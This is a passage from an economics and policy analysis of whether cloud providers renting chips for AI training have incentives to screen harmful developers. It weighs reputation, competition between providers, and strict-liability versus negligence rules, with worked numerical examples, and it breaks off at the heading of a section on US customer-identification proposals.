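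Choi and Jeon (2023), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, ask which side a platform favours when its users and advertisers want different things. For example, a platform that can collect half of advertisers' gains, and whose users won't leave, might consider a privacy rule worth $1 to each user that would cost advertisers $1.50 per user. If the platform can charge users, it raises their price by $1, loses 75 cents of advertising income, and adopts the rule, even though the rule creates a combined loss of 50 cents per user. If the service has to be free, the platform would only lose the 75 cents, so it rejects the rule. It would even accept a change that gave advertisers $1 and cost users $2. Choi and Jeon add that strong competition for users can reverse a free service's bias toward advertisers.

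Cloud providers bill for chip-hours, which resembles a fixed fee per sale. On Teh's account, a provider that charges this way should favour rules that help it sell more chip-hours. In a marketplace, this incentive can lead to strict standards, because buyers who receive bad goods stop returning. But a cloud provider's buyers are developers, and a rule against harmful training runs protects other people. Such a rule would attract few, if any, more developers, and might put off some who fear delays or mistakes.

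Hua and Spier find that their results stay the same if the platform charges a flat membership fee to the businesses it keeps, so hourly billing isn't itself the reason providers don't screen. The incentive would change if the provider could keep a payment, such as the application fee in the earlier example, after refusing a customer. A customer that pays by the hour stops paying when the provider cuts it off.

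A provider that bills by the hour loses less profit if it refuses service late in a training run than if it refuses early. If a 96-day run would earn the provider $50 million in profit, stopping it after 72 days gives up only $12.5 million. By then the provider has also had more time to collect evidence, but the developer may already have saved a nearly finished copy of the model.

By Choi and Jeon's argument, a provider has a reason to offer developers more secrecy than would be best for everyone. It can charge developers more for keeping their code and data private, but it can't charge hospital patients for being safer. The large cloud companies' promises not to look at customers' data fit this argument.

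A commission or a share of revenue works more like the games shop's 30%. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so a percentage of its sales is closer to a percentage of its profit than it would be for a maker of physical goods. A provider paid this way would lose money if a safety rule stopped the developer from selling to risky buyers, even if the developer did the same amount of training.

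### Reputation

Providers might still screen to protect their reputation. If the provider in the numerical example loses R in future business each time one of its customers does harm, its expected loss from a harmful customer is 0.2 × R. It earns 10 from that customer, so it begins to screen when R is greater than 50. It would choose the best effort of 0.4 only if R were 90, which is almost as large as the harm itself, 100.

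Companies do suffer losses of this kind when they mistreat their own customers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally said nothing until a case was over, so investors learned of each penalty on a single date. The study covered 40 cases, after excluding those where the news had leaked or other events could have moved the price.

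In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation explain little of the drop, since they averaged about 0.3% of the company's value. In the 14 cases where the victims were third parties, shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Fines in those cases were a little larger relative to the company's value.

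The third-party cases include firms that failed to make the checks meant to stop their clients from laundering money. Regulators want cloud providers to make similar checks, but investors seem not to have minded when these firms didn't. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small effect, and Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator hadn't found something worse. A VoxEU column about the study concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

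Research on pollution, where the victims are also mostly outsiders, has found much the same. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly's *Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

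A disaster caused by an AI model might attract far more attention than a money-laundering fine, and governments that buy cloud services might drop a provider that had ignored obvious warnings. Reputation would then have some of the force of legal liability, at least for harms that the public can trace to a particular provider. In the hospital example, investigators would have to trace the attack from the gang to the model, then to its developer, and then to the neocloud. But reputation could also discourage screening, because developers would soon hear if a provider cut off a training run by mistake.

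## How competition between providers changes the incentive to screen

A developer that one provider turns away may find another to host the same training run. The basic screening model leaves this out because it has only one provider. With rivals, a refusal can cost the provider just as much but protect outsiders far less. Rivals can also push each other to screen harder, but only under conditions that chip rental mostly doesn't meet.

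### Who rents out computing

AWS, Microsoft and Google receive most of the money businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Businesses spent $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. AWS had 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3% and CoreWeave 2%. The combined share of the top three has hardly changed. It was between 61% and 63% in the same quarter of the three previous years, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

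Some national markets are more concentrated. Koo and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in the provision of cloud computing services*, a background note for the OECD, report that Amazon and Microsoft together have up to 80% of the market in some of the largest member economies. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reports in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of infrastructure rental in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5–10%.

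These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, so they are a poor guide to who could host a large training run. The CMA treats AI chips as a separate business because they don't substitute for ordinary cloud servers and only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rent them. Newcomers also seem to do better in that business. The CMA found substantial barriers to entry in infrastructure rental as a whole, but TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. A rule that named today's largest providers could soon miss important ones.

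SpaceX, which entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in 2026, also trains its own models. A developer that owns enough chips doesn't need a cloud provider, so no provider can stop it from training by refusing service. Anthropic and OpenAI are also on Synergy's list. They rent nearly all their hardware, so they are presumably included because businesses pay them for access to their models.

Chinese companies hold about a tenth of the market and are largely beyond the reach of US and European regulators. Besides Alibaba, Haranas lists Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and three telephone companies with around 1% each. Alibaba's cloud business recently took in $7.1 billion from outside customers in one quarter, about 20 times the $360 million it would cost to rent H100s at AWS's list price for a training run of 10^26 operations. Alibaba is evidently big enough to take on such a customer, but it may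 not have enough advanced chips to spare.

### Which customers can leave

Ordinary business customers rarely switch cloud providers, and the CMA found that fewer than 1% do so in a year. One reason is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. Another is that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so customers who switch have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they still tend to spend most of their money with one.

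Many customers also sign committed spend agreements, in which they promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. The CMA concluded that these agreements do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can profitably compete against them. But it objected to egress fees, and its investigators recommended a further inquiry that could have led to binding rules for AWS and Microsoft.

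That inquiry has not happened. The two companies agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch providers and to lower them for those who use several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that these commitments are not binding. By October 2026 the CMA thought the companies could do more, according to its page *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

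Egress fees matter very little for a training run. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, and 17 trillion tokens of text take up about 70 terabytes. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving the model would cost about $100 and moving the text about $3,500, while the developer's rent would be in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Video would cost more to move, but still little compared with the rent.

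Chips are harder to replace than data because a developer needs a provider with thousands of them free and may have adapted its code to one provider's chip design. The leading developers have prepared for this difficulty by signing with several providers. Anthropic has minimum commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so if one of them refused a training run, Anthropic could move it to capacity reserved with another and delay other work. A refusal by Microsoft would have been harder for OpenAI to work around when Microsoft was its exclusive provider.

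This pattern resembles a competitive bottleneck, in which platforms compete hardest for customers who use only one of them. In the cloud, those customers are mostly ordinary businesses. A hyperscaler therefore has good reason to act on whatever annoys these businesses, and it can be firmer with developers who want to reach them through its catalogue. A developer that loses its place there can't reach the same buyers through a rival's catalogue, although it can try to sell to them directly. Renting out chips doesn't give a provider this leverage, because developers can train a model just as well on another provider's H100s.

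Even a catalogue of AI models may do little to tie customers to a cloud provider. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AI played only a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that to change.

### When a refused customer goes elsewhere

Suppose a refused customer finds another provider with probability s. If serving the customer would do expected harm H to outsiders and bring the provider a total margin M, then

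harm prevented by refusing = (1 − s) × H

cost to the provider of refusing = M

The cost doesn't depend on s, because the provider loses the customer whether or not another provider serves them. In the earlier made-up example, if nobody else will serve the developer, the provider gives up $50 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. If s is 0.9, it gives up the same $50 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm.

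Refusing still produces a net benefit overall. A rival that earns the same margin gains $45 million on average, so the combined profit of all providers falls by only $5 million, while outsiders are $10 million better off. But the provider that refuses loses $50 million, most of which goes to a competitor.

Displacement can therefore discourage refusal even by a provider that cares as much about outsiders' losses as about its own profit. Such a provider would refuse this developer only if (1 − s) × 100 were more than 50, that is, if s were below 0.5. A provider worried about its reputation, by contrast, avoids all of the blame by refusing, even when its refusal prevents little of the harm, because the public will blame whichever company hosted the training run if the model later causes a disaster.

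The value of s depends partly on how many providers could do the job. Suppose there are n others, and each would turn the customer away with probability q, either because it has no free chips or because it has doubts of its own. If they decide independently,

s = 1 − q^n

If each of the other providers independently has an 80% chance of refusing a customer, a customer turned away by one provider has a 49% chance of being accepted elsewhere when there are three others, and an 89% chance when there are ten. A refusal is therefore more likely to keep the customer from getting compute in a concentrated market. It is also more likely to do so if providers use similar tests, because a customer that fails one will probably fail the next.

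A chip shortage makes it cheaper for a provider to refuse a customer. It also makes the refusal more effective, because the customer will have trouble finding chips elsewhere. A glut reverses both effects, so a provider that promises during a shortage to turn away dangerous customers may find the promise much more expensive to keep once it has idle machines.

Competition also drives down margins, so a provider gives up less money when it refuses a customer. If s is 0.9 but rivals have pushed M down to $5 million, the provider with a conscience will refuse after all, since it gives up $5 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The largest providers' margins don't seem to be that thin. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, although this was for cloud services in general. A provider that cares only about profit still has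 no reason to screen when margins are thinner.

### A duty on every provider

A law that makes all providers refuse the same customers reduces s, though some customers will still get compute by going abroad or buying their own chips. The table uses the same example, with amounts in millions of dollars, and assumes that whoever serves the customer instead earns the same margin. The value of 0.2 for a general duty is made up.

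| Who refuses | s | Harm prevented | Refusing provider's loss | Gain to another provider | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, alone | 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Every provider the law reaches | 0.2 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Every provider in the world | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The general duty prevents eight times as much harm as the lone refusal, but the provider that has to refuse still loses the same $50 million. It has no more reason to comply voluntarily than it had to refuse alone, so the duty needs penalties to enforce it.

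Requiring every provider to screen also makes screening easier to pay for. If only one provider spends $1 million checking each large customer, it can't raise its price by that much without losing customers to rivals that don't check. If they all have to spend it, competitive prices will rise to cover most of the cost.

Some providers might even want such a law. Suppose two neoclouds could each earn $50 million from a dangerous developer, but each expects to lose $60 million in future business if anyone trains the model, because a disaster would frighten customers away from the whole industry. Each would refuse the developer if it were sure the other would too, since it would expect to lose more than it earned by accepting. But a neocloud that expects the other to accept also expects to lose the $60 million anyway, so it might as well compete for the $50 million. A duty on both would assure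 each that the other will refuse. They could try to agree privately instead, but competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott.

The argument for a general duty depends on the quality of the test, because harmless customers also benefit from being able to switch providers. A start-up that one provider refuses by mistake can usually go to another, but under a general duty it may have nowhere to go. In the earlier example of a test applied to 10,000 customers, refusing everyone flagged did about $920 million more damage than it prevented. If 90% of the refused customers, harmful and harmless alike, found another provider, the net damage would fall to about $92 million. Making every provider act on a test magnifies its effect, good or bad, so a duty to refuse flagged customers automatically would do far more damage than a duty to investigate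 them.

### A neocloud with few customers

Refusing a customer is a bigger decision for a small provider. A $250 million contract is about half a percent of AWS's current quarterly revenue, but it would have been about a sixth of CoreWeave's at the end of 2025. Either company would lose $50 million in profit by refusing the contract, but a company with debts and few other customers might not survive the loss. A company that may not last also has less reason to protect its reputation. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will find it hard to become profitable and that he expects some to merge.

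A neocloud's customers are also less attached to it. The CMA's *Prevalence of multi-cloud* assumes that customers of smaller providers are more likely to use several clouds, so a developer that dislikes a neocloud's screening questions may already have an account elsewhere.

Screening costs more per customer at a small provider. A screening team that costs $5 million a year comes to $50,000 per customer for a provider with 100 large customers, and $1 million for one with five. But a provider with five customers hardly needs software to identify them, because its managers have probably met them all. Lack of information is therefore less of an obstacle than the lack of an incentive to ask questions that customers may not welcome.

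A lax neocloud will also take on the customers that stricter providers refuse. Suppose a hyperscaler has 100 large customers, of whom ten are harmful, and its screening catches four. A neocloud has ten customers, of whom one is harmful. If those four move to the neocloud, the harmful share of its customers rises from 10% to 36% (five of 14). The neocloud may even be able to charge them more, since they have fewer alternatives. So an exemption for small providers would be risky unless it depended on how many chips a customer rents, because a provider with a small share of the cloud market can still have enough chips for a very large training run.

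### When rivals compete on safety

Competition can instead strengthen the incentive to screen when the customers who choose between platforms are also the people at risk. When Hua and Spier add a second platform to their model, businesses can join both, but each user chooses one after seeing how hard each screens. Because users suffer the harm, a platform that screens harder wins users from its rival, and businesses pay it for access to them.

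How many users it wins depends on how attached they are. Let τ be the amount that a platform's keenest user would give up to stay with it, and suppose users' preferences are spread evenly between the two extremes. If nobody pays damages, platform 1 attracts

share of users = 1/2 + λ × θ_b × d × (e_1 − e_2) / (2τ)

where e_1 and e_2 are the two platforms' screening efforts. Hua and Spier give no numbers, but their formula works with the earlier ones. The harm that a user expects without any screening, λ × θ_b × d, is then 2. Each user brings the platform 10 − e − e², which is 10 in fees minus the fees lost from refused businesses and the cost of the tests. If the two platforms are alike, each chooses the effort at which

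τ = 2 × (10 − e − e²) / (1 + 2e)

| Users' attachment τ | Each platform's effort | Best effort for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 5.3 | 1 | 0.4 |

Two competing platforms screen too little when users are strongly attached to one of them, as a monopolist does, and too much when users see them as close substitutes. They screen too much because part of a platform's gain from screening harder comes from taking users from its rival, whose loss cancels that part of the gain. Hua and Spier assume that catching every harmful business would be impossibly expensive, and find that very close rivals keep raising their screening effort until they have no profit left.

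Competition can also stop platforms from cutting prices to keep harmful businesses. In the earlier example, when harmful businesses expect to pay damages of 12 for each harm, a monopolist charges 9.6 instead of 10 so that they stay. If the platform has a rival, the lower price would also drive away users who could tell that it had let harmful businesses in. As long as τ is below about 28, both platforms therefore charge 10 and the harmful businesses leave.

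All of this depends on the users being the victims. Hua and Spier don't work out what competing platforms do when the harm falls on outsiders, but the answer follows from their formula. In that case users don't care how hard a platform screens, so each platform gets half of them however much it screens. Screening then only adds to a platform's costs, so it does best by not screening at all, however close the competition.

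In intermediate cases, users can avoid a fraction δ of the harm by choosing the safer platform, and the platforms start to screen only when τ is below 20 × δ. If δ is 1%, τ has to be below 0.2, which means that even a platform's most attached user would leave over a difference worth a tenth of the expected harm. Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch in a year, so most are probably far more attached than that.

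Developers are the customers who compare chip rental providers, and they are also the ones being screened. Competition for their business should improve their protection against thieves, but it reduces screening because developers also value secrecy. This pressure is stronger when developers can switch providers more easily.

Business customers who buy models from a catalogue are closer to the users Hua and Spier describe. A bank that builds a service on a careless developer's model may lose its own data, so catalogues could plausibly compete on how well they check the models they sell. This would require catalogues to show customers what they check, and customers to be willing to switch.

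Unlike most buyers, governments have reason to care about harm to people who never use the cloud. A government could refuse to buy from any provider that didn't screen its largest AI customers. In the UK, AWS and Microsoft appear to be the largest suppliers to the public sector, according to the CMA, so they would have the most to lose. The threat would have little effect on a neocloud that sells only to AI developers.

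## Making the provider liable for harm its customers cause

Harmful customers are profitable for a provider that nobody can sue, and reputation and competition do little to change this in chip rental. A legislature or court could change it by making the provider pay for harm its customers cause. Legal scholars call a company in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have been able to prevent. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples.

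Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, applies Kraakman's framework to internet companies. Under this framework, a gatekeeper should be liable only if penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers themselves, because they are hard to find or can't pay, and only if the gatekeeper can prevent the harm at a reasonably low cost. The economics of screening and competition add two conditions for cloud providers. The provider must lack sufficient reason to act without liability, and the customers it refuses must be unable to get the same service from another provider.

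Cloud providers clearly lack a reason to act. If every provider is liable, customers refused by one will find it harder to switch to another. Whether providers can screen out harmful customers cheaply is more doubtful, because they can identify their largest customers at little cost but have no test for which of them are harmful. The remaining question is whether AI developers can pay for the harm they do.

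### Developers who can't pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, and take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since a court can't take more than that. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

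The developer in the earlier made-up example trains a model with a 2% chance of doing $5 billion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. If the developer has $50 million in assets, it expects to pay only $1 million in damages. Suppose that safety tests costing $20 million would halve the risk. They would reduce the expected harm by $50 million but save the developer only $500,000, so it wouldn't run them. It would need more than $2 billion in assets for the tests to save it more than they cost.

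The leading developers could probably pay $5 billion, which is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But much of a developer's value depends on investors' hopes for future sales, and those hopes might collapse if its model caused a disaster. Victims would also have to compete with other creditors, including cloud providers from which the developer had committed to buy capacity. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could exceed any developer's means. So newcomers are judgment-proof for large harms, and even the leading developers are judgment-proof for the largest.

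Insurance could help, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. For the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses that victims would otherwise bear. The law could require insurance. The developer in the example would then pay a premium of about $100 million, and would drop the project if it expected to earn less than that.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can make customers less careful if they can't. An insurer of AI developers could ask for test results before covering a model, though it would have as much trouble as a cloud provider judging what the model might do. The law could instead require developers to hold $5 billion in assets, but that would exclude start-ups that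 could afford to pay $100 million for the risk they create.

Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to someone who has assets and some control over the wrongdoer. A hyperscaler has assets, and during a training run it has some control over the customer.

### How much liability is enough

In the numerical example of screening, one customer in ten is harmful. Each harmful customer pays 10 for a service worth 12 to it and has a 20% chance of doing harm of 100. Suppose that customers pay no damages, but the provider must pay L each time one of them does harm. Its total margin on a harmful customer is then 10 − 0.2 × L, and its most profitable screening effort is

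e = 0.1 × (0.2 × L − 10) / 2 = 0.01 × L − 0.5

or zero if that is negative. For every 100 customers, the results are:

| Provider's liability L | Total margin on a harmful customer | Effort | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 820 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 820 |
| 70 | −4 | 0.2 | 864 | 832 |
| 90 | −8 | 0.4 | 836 | 836 |
| 100 | −10 | 0.5 | 825 | 835 |

Liability of up to 50 compensates some victims but prevents no harm, because the provider still profits at least as much from serving harmful customers as from looking for them. Capping damages too low has the same effect. In the $250 million contract example, the provider earns $50 million from a developer with a 2% chance of doing harm. It would refuse the contract only if it expected to pay more than $2.5 billion when the harm occurred.

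Liability of 90 produces the efficient effort of 0.4, while liability for the full harm of 100 produces too much effort. Hua and Spier explain that the provider ignores what harmful customers gain from the service. At full liability, removing one makes the provider 10 better off but raises total welfare by only 8, because the customer loses 2. To correct for this, the court has to reduce the provider's expected damages by 2, which means lowering L by 2 / 0.2 = 10, to 90.

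Some people may object to counting a harmful customer's gain as a benefit to society. If a court ignored that gain of 2, full liability would be right. Even if the gain counts, society loses only 1 for every 100 customers when liability is set at 100 instead of 90, but loses 16 when it is set at 50. A court that isn't sure of the numbers should therefore err on the high side, at least if the provider never refuses safe customers by mistake.

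Provider liability works much better if customers can also pay for some of the harm. Suppose harmful customers expect to pay 12 for each harm, perhaps because the law requires a little insurance. As in the earlier analysis of pricing, a provider with no liability then cuts everyone's price from 10 to 9.6 to keep the harmful customers. If the provider must also pay more than 30 for each harm, it earns more by charging 10 and letting them leave. Welfare rises to 900 without any screening, although customers and provider together are liable for less than half the harm. This result depends on harmful customers being less willing to pay than safe ones, which may not be true of a well-funded developer.

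### Customers who bring in other business

Hua and Spier's calculation leaves out the profit a customer brings the provider from other customers. To extend it, suppose that this profit is 4 for every customer, safe or harmful, for example because the customer's model attracts buyers to the provider's catalogue. The total margin on a harmful customer becomes 14 − 0.2 × L, and the provider's effort becomes 0.01 × L − 0.7. The provider therefore begins to screen at a liability of 70 instead of 50.

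| Provider's liability L | Effort without cross-side value | Effort with cross-side value of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The right level of liability depends on where the 4 comes from. If the catalogue gives buyers something they couldn't have had elsewhere, the 4 is a real gain to society. Removing a harmful customer then makes society better off by only 4 instead of 8, so the efficient effort falls to 0.2. Liability of 90 is still right, because it leads the provider to choose that effort.

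If the provider has only taken the 4 from a rival's catalogue, society gains nothing from it. The efficient effort stays at 0.4, but liability of 90 produces an effort of only 0.2. To raise it to 0.4, the court would have to set liability at 110, more than the harm itself. Hua and Spier's main results allow for damages above the harm as long as they aren't too large. If half of the 4 came from rivals, the right liability would be 100, because the effect of the provider ignoring its rivals' losses would offset the effect of it ignoring the harmful customer's gain.

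Cross-side effects therefore make a liable provider police less, because they raise the liability needed to make it start. They justify damages above the usual level only to the extent that the provider's gains are its rivals' losses. Hyperscalers compete for many of the same business customers, so some of what a popular model earns for a provider's catalogue probably comes from rivals.

A catalogue may need less liability when its buyers are themselves at risk. In the earlier example with careless developers, where buyers could see how hard the provider screened, Hua and Spier's formula gives an efficient liability of 90 if buyers ignore the harm. It falls to 80 if they take half the harm into account and to zero if they take nine-tenths into account. If buyers can't see the provider's effort, the efficient liability is still about 89 even when they take all the harm into account.

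### Refusing too many customers

Hamdani's main argument is that strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, leads gatekeepers to refuse too much. In the example, each photograph on a website is worth $200 to the site's owner, but one in ten infringes a copyright and does $1,000 of harm. The owner can choose between two filters, each costing $20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the lawful ones.

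| Filter | Net value to an owner who hosts the site | Cost to an outside host |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $100 |
| A | $120 | $70 |
| B | $110 | $60 |

An owner who hosts the site and is liable for infringement chooses filter A, which is also best for society. An outside host that charges a fixed fee chooses filter B, because it is liable for infringements but loses nothing when it removes a lawful photograph.

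A cloud provider loses money when it refuses a safe customer. If it charges customers all that the service is worth to them, it bears the whole loss from a mistaken refusal. Hua and Spier find that liability should then be at least as high with false alarms as without them. Their disagreement with Hamdani is about how much of the customer's benefit the provider captures, and competition reduces that amount.

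The numerical example can show how much this matters. Take the earlier case in which the provider refuses 0.5% of safe customers for every 10% of harmful ones it catches, so that the efficient effort is 0.175. That effort gives welfare of 823 for every 100 customers, against 820 with no screening. Now compare a price of 10 with a price of 5, which competition might produce:

| Price | Liability that gives the efficient effort | Effort under full liability | Welfare under full liability |
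|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.275 | 822 |
| 5 | 54 | 0.64 | 802 |

At a price of 5, full liability is worse than none because the provider loses little by refusing customers and so screens almost four times as hard as it should. The calculation assumes that safe customers the provider refuses get no service elsewhere, which is more likely if every provider is liable. Full strict liability is therefore a poor fit for a neocloud with thin margins, even though that kind of provider is the most likely to accept customers that others refuse.

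Hamdani doubts that customers would solve the problem by moving to providers that refuse less. Customers can't easily observe how a provider screens, and a provider that advertised lax screening would give evidence to anyone who sued it. A provider and a customer may also find it too expensive to negotiate over each refusal.

These obstacles are smaller for a $250 million training run than for a website. The developer and the provider already negotiate, and the provider can explain its concerns before refusing. The developer could also promise to reimburse the provider for any damages. Such a promise is worth most from a developer with plenty of money, so provider liability would most hurt start-ups that can't make a credible one, whether or not they are dangerous.

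Liability may also change prices and the number of new products. In *Platform Liability and Innovation* (2021, final version 2026), Jeon, Lefouili and Madio study a marketplace where innovators compete with sellers of imitations, some of them illegal. Stricter screening protects innovators from imitations, but it also reduces competition, so buyers get less from the marketplace and some leave. Suppose an innovator's profit per buyer rises from $1.00 to $1.20. If 10% of buyers leave, its total profit rises by 8% and more firms will develop new products. If 25% leave, its profit falls by 10% and fewer will.

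Jeon and colleagues find that liability can also raise or lower the marketplace's commission. If liability reduces innovation, the marketplace, innovators, imitators and buyers are all worse off.

Their victims sell on the marketplace, unlike the patients in the hospital example, so the result doesn't apply directly here. But liability could raise the price of computing for honest developers. If liability is 90, the provider in the original example spends 124 on damages and tests for every 96 customers. Passing this on would raise the price from 10 to about 11.3. The safe customers in that example would leave if the price rose, so the provider bears the cost. Developers with better projects would probably pay some of it.

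### Strict liability or negligence

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) points out that somebody then has to define reasonable care and the victim has to prove the company fell short of it. Hamdani sees negligence as one answer to excessive refusal, because a court can set the standard with customers' interests in mind.

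Negligence also works better against companies that can't pay for all the harm they do. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $20 million to reduce the risk of harm from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the spending saves it an expected 1% of its assets, so it is worthwhile only if the developer has more than $2 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, so the spending saves it an expected 2% of its assets and is worthwhile if it has more than $1 billion.

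Shavell's general result assumes that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. In this example, though, negligence still works better if the developer pays for the tests out of its assets.

The same reasoning applies to a provider that might go bankrupt. Suppose a court requires screening effort of 0.4 and makes a provider pay damages if it does less. For every 100 customers, the required effort reduces the provider's profit from 1,000 to 944. If it makes no effort, it expects to pay 2 × L in damages, so it will comply if L is more than 28. Under strict liability, L would have to be 90 to produce the same effort. A neocloud that could pay only 40 would therefore ignore strict liability but comply with a negligence rule. Adding the cross-side value of 4 raises the threshold for complying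 from 28 to 36.

These figures assume that victims can trace every harm to the provider. If they could trace only half, damages would have to double, to 180 under strict liability and 56 under negligence. In one case Jeon and colleagues analyze, negligence likewise does better when victims struggle to prove their losses.

Under negligence, a careful provider pays nothing, even for harm caused by the six in ten harmful customers its screening misses. Victims go uncompensated, and the provider has less reason to raise its price or reduce its business. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that when customers pay a positive price and the victims are bystanders, more customers take part under negligence than under strict liability. In the cloud, this would mean more honest developers but also more harmful ones.

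The larger difficulty is that no court knows what an effort of 0.4 would involve in practice for a training run. A court could reasonably expect a provider to verify a large customer's identity and follow up obvious warnings. Beyond that, it would have to judge screening methods that hardly anyone has tried, perhaps after a disaster, when the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. An official standard would make negligence easier to apply, which is one argument for combining liability with duties to identify and report customers.

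### What the law says now

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects internet platforms from most liability for content that their users create. In one case that Hua and Spier mention, people sued Google after an advertiser tricked them into buying mobile phone services, and the court dismissed the suit under Section 230. The law also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

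The European Union's Digital Services Act exempts hosting companies from liability for illegal content they don't know about, and requires them to act quickly once they do. Lefouili and Madio report critics' concern that the older e-Commerce Directive gave companies a reason not to look for illegal content, since it had no clause protecting voluntary checks. The Digital Services Act added one.

These protections may not cover training runs. The EU law counts cloud computing as hosting, so a provider can claim the exemption for files that customers store on its machines. But both laws concern information that users publish or store. The patients in the hospital example would complain that the neocloud supplied the computing used to make a dangerous tool, and a court might decide that neither protection applied.

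Even without immunity, the neocloud would be liable only if the patients could show that it owed them a duty of care and that its failure led to the attack, despite a developer and a criminal gang coming in between. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services. The Court emphasized that the companies offered those services to the general public and had given the group no special help. A provider that negotiates a contract for 30,000 chips knows its customer much better than those companies knew their users, but it may know just as little about any particular crime.

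The hospital example resembles an older debate about computer viruses. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, questioned why internet service providers were largely immune from liability when malicious code spread through their networks. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, shows that US environmental, employment and consumer protection laws are already stricter, requiring large companies to police other businesses they deal with and making them liable if they don't. Van Loo also disputes the common belief that a company can escape this liability by outsourcing the work or creating a subsidiary.

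Courts have disagreed about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective goods sold by other companies. Hua and Spier describe a 2019 federal appeals court ruling that Amazon was not the seller of goods other companies offered on its site, and so was not strictly liable for defects. In 2020 a California court found that Amazon could be liable for a laptop battery it had stored and shipped for another seller. A year later, a court found Amazon liable for a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly from abroad. The court reasoned that Amazon was instrumental in the sale and well placed to reduce accidents at a reasonable cost. That reasoning would apply more easily to a catalogue of AI models than to chip rental.

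A mother sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims against both companies proceed. Google had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing, but the mother also alleged that Google had helped develop the underlying technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case leaves open whether supplying cloud computing alone would have been enough to make Google liable.

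The EU has made it easier to sue developers. A directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defect claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive mainly covers companies that make, import or distribute a product, so a provider that only rented out the chips for a training run would probably fall outside it.

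## Duties to identify, report and license customers

In a lawsuit, a court decides after the damage how careful the provider should have been. Governments can instead tell providers in advance what they must find out about customers, what they must report, and which customers they need permission to serve. The United States has tried all three since 2021, but its broadest proposals never took effect, and the rules now in force mostly concern the country a customer comes from.

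### The first American proposals

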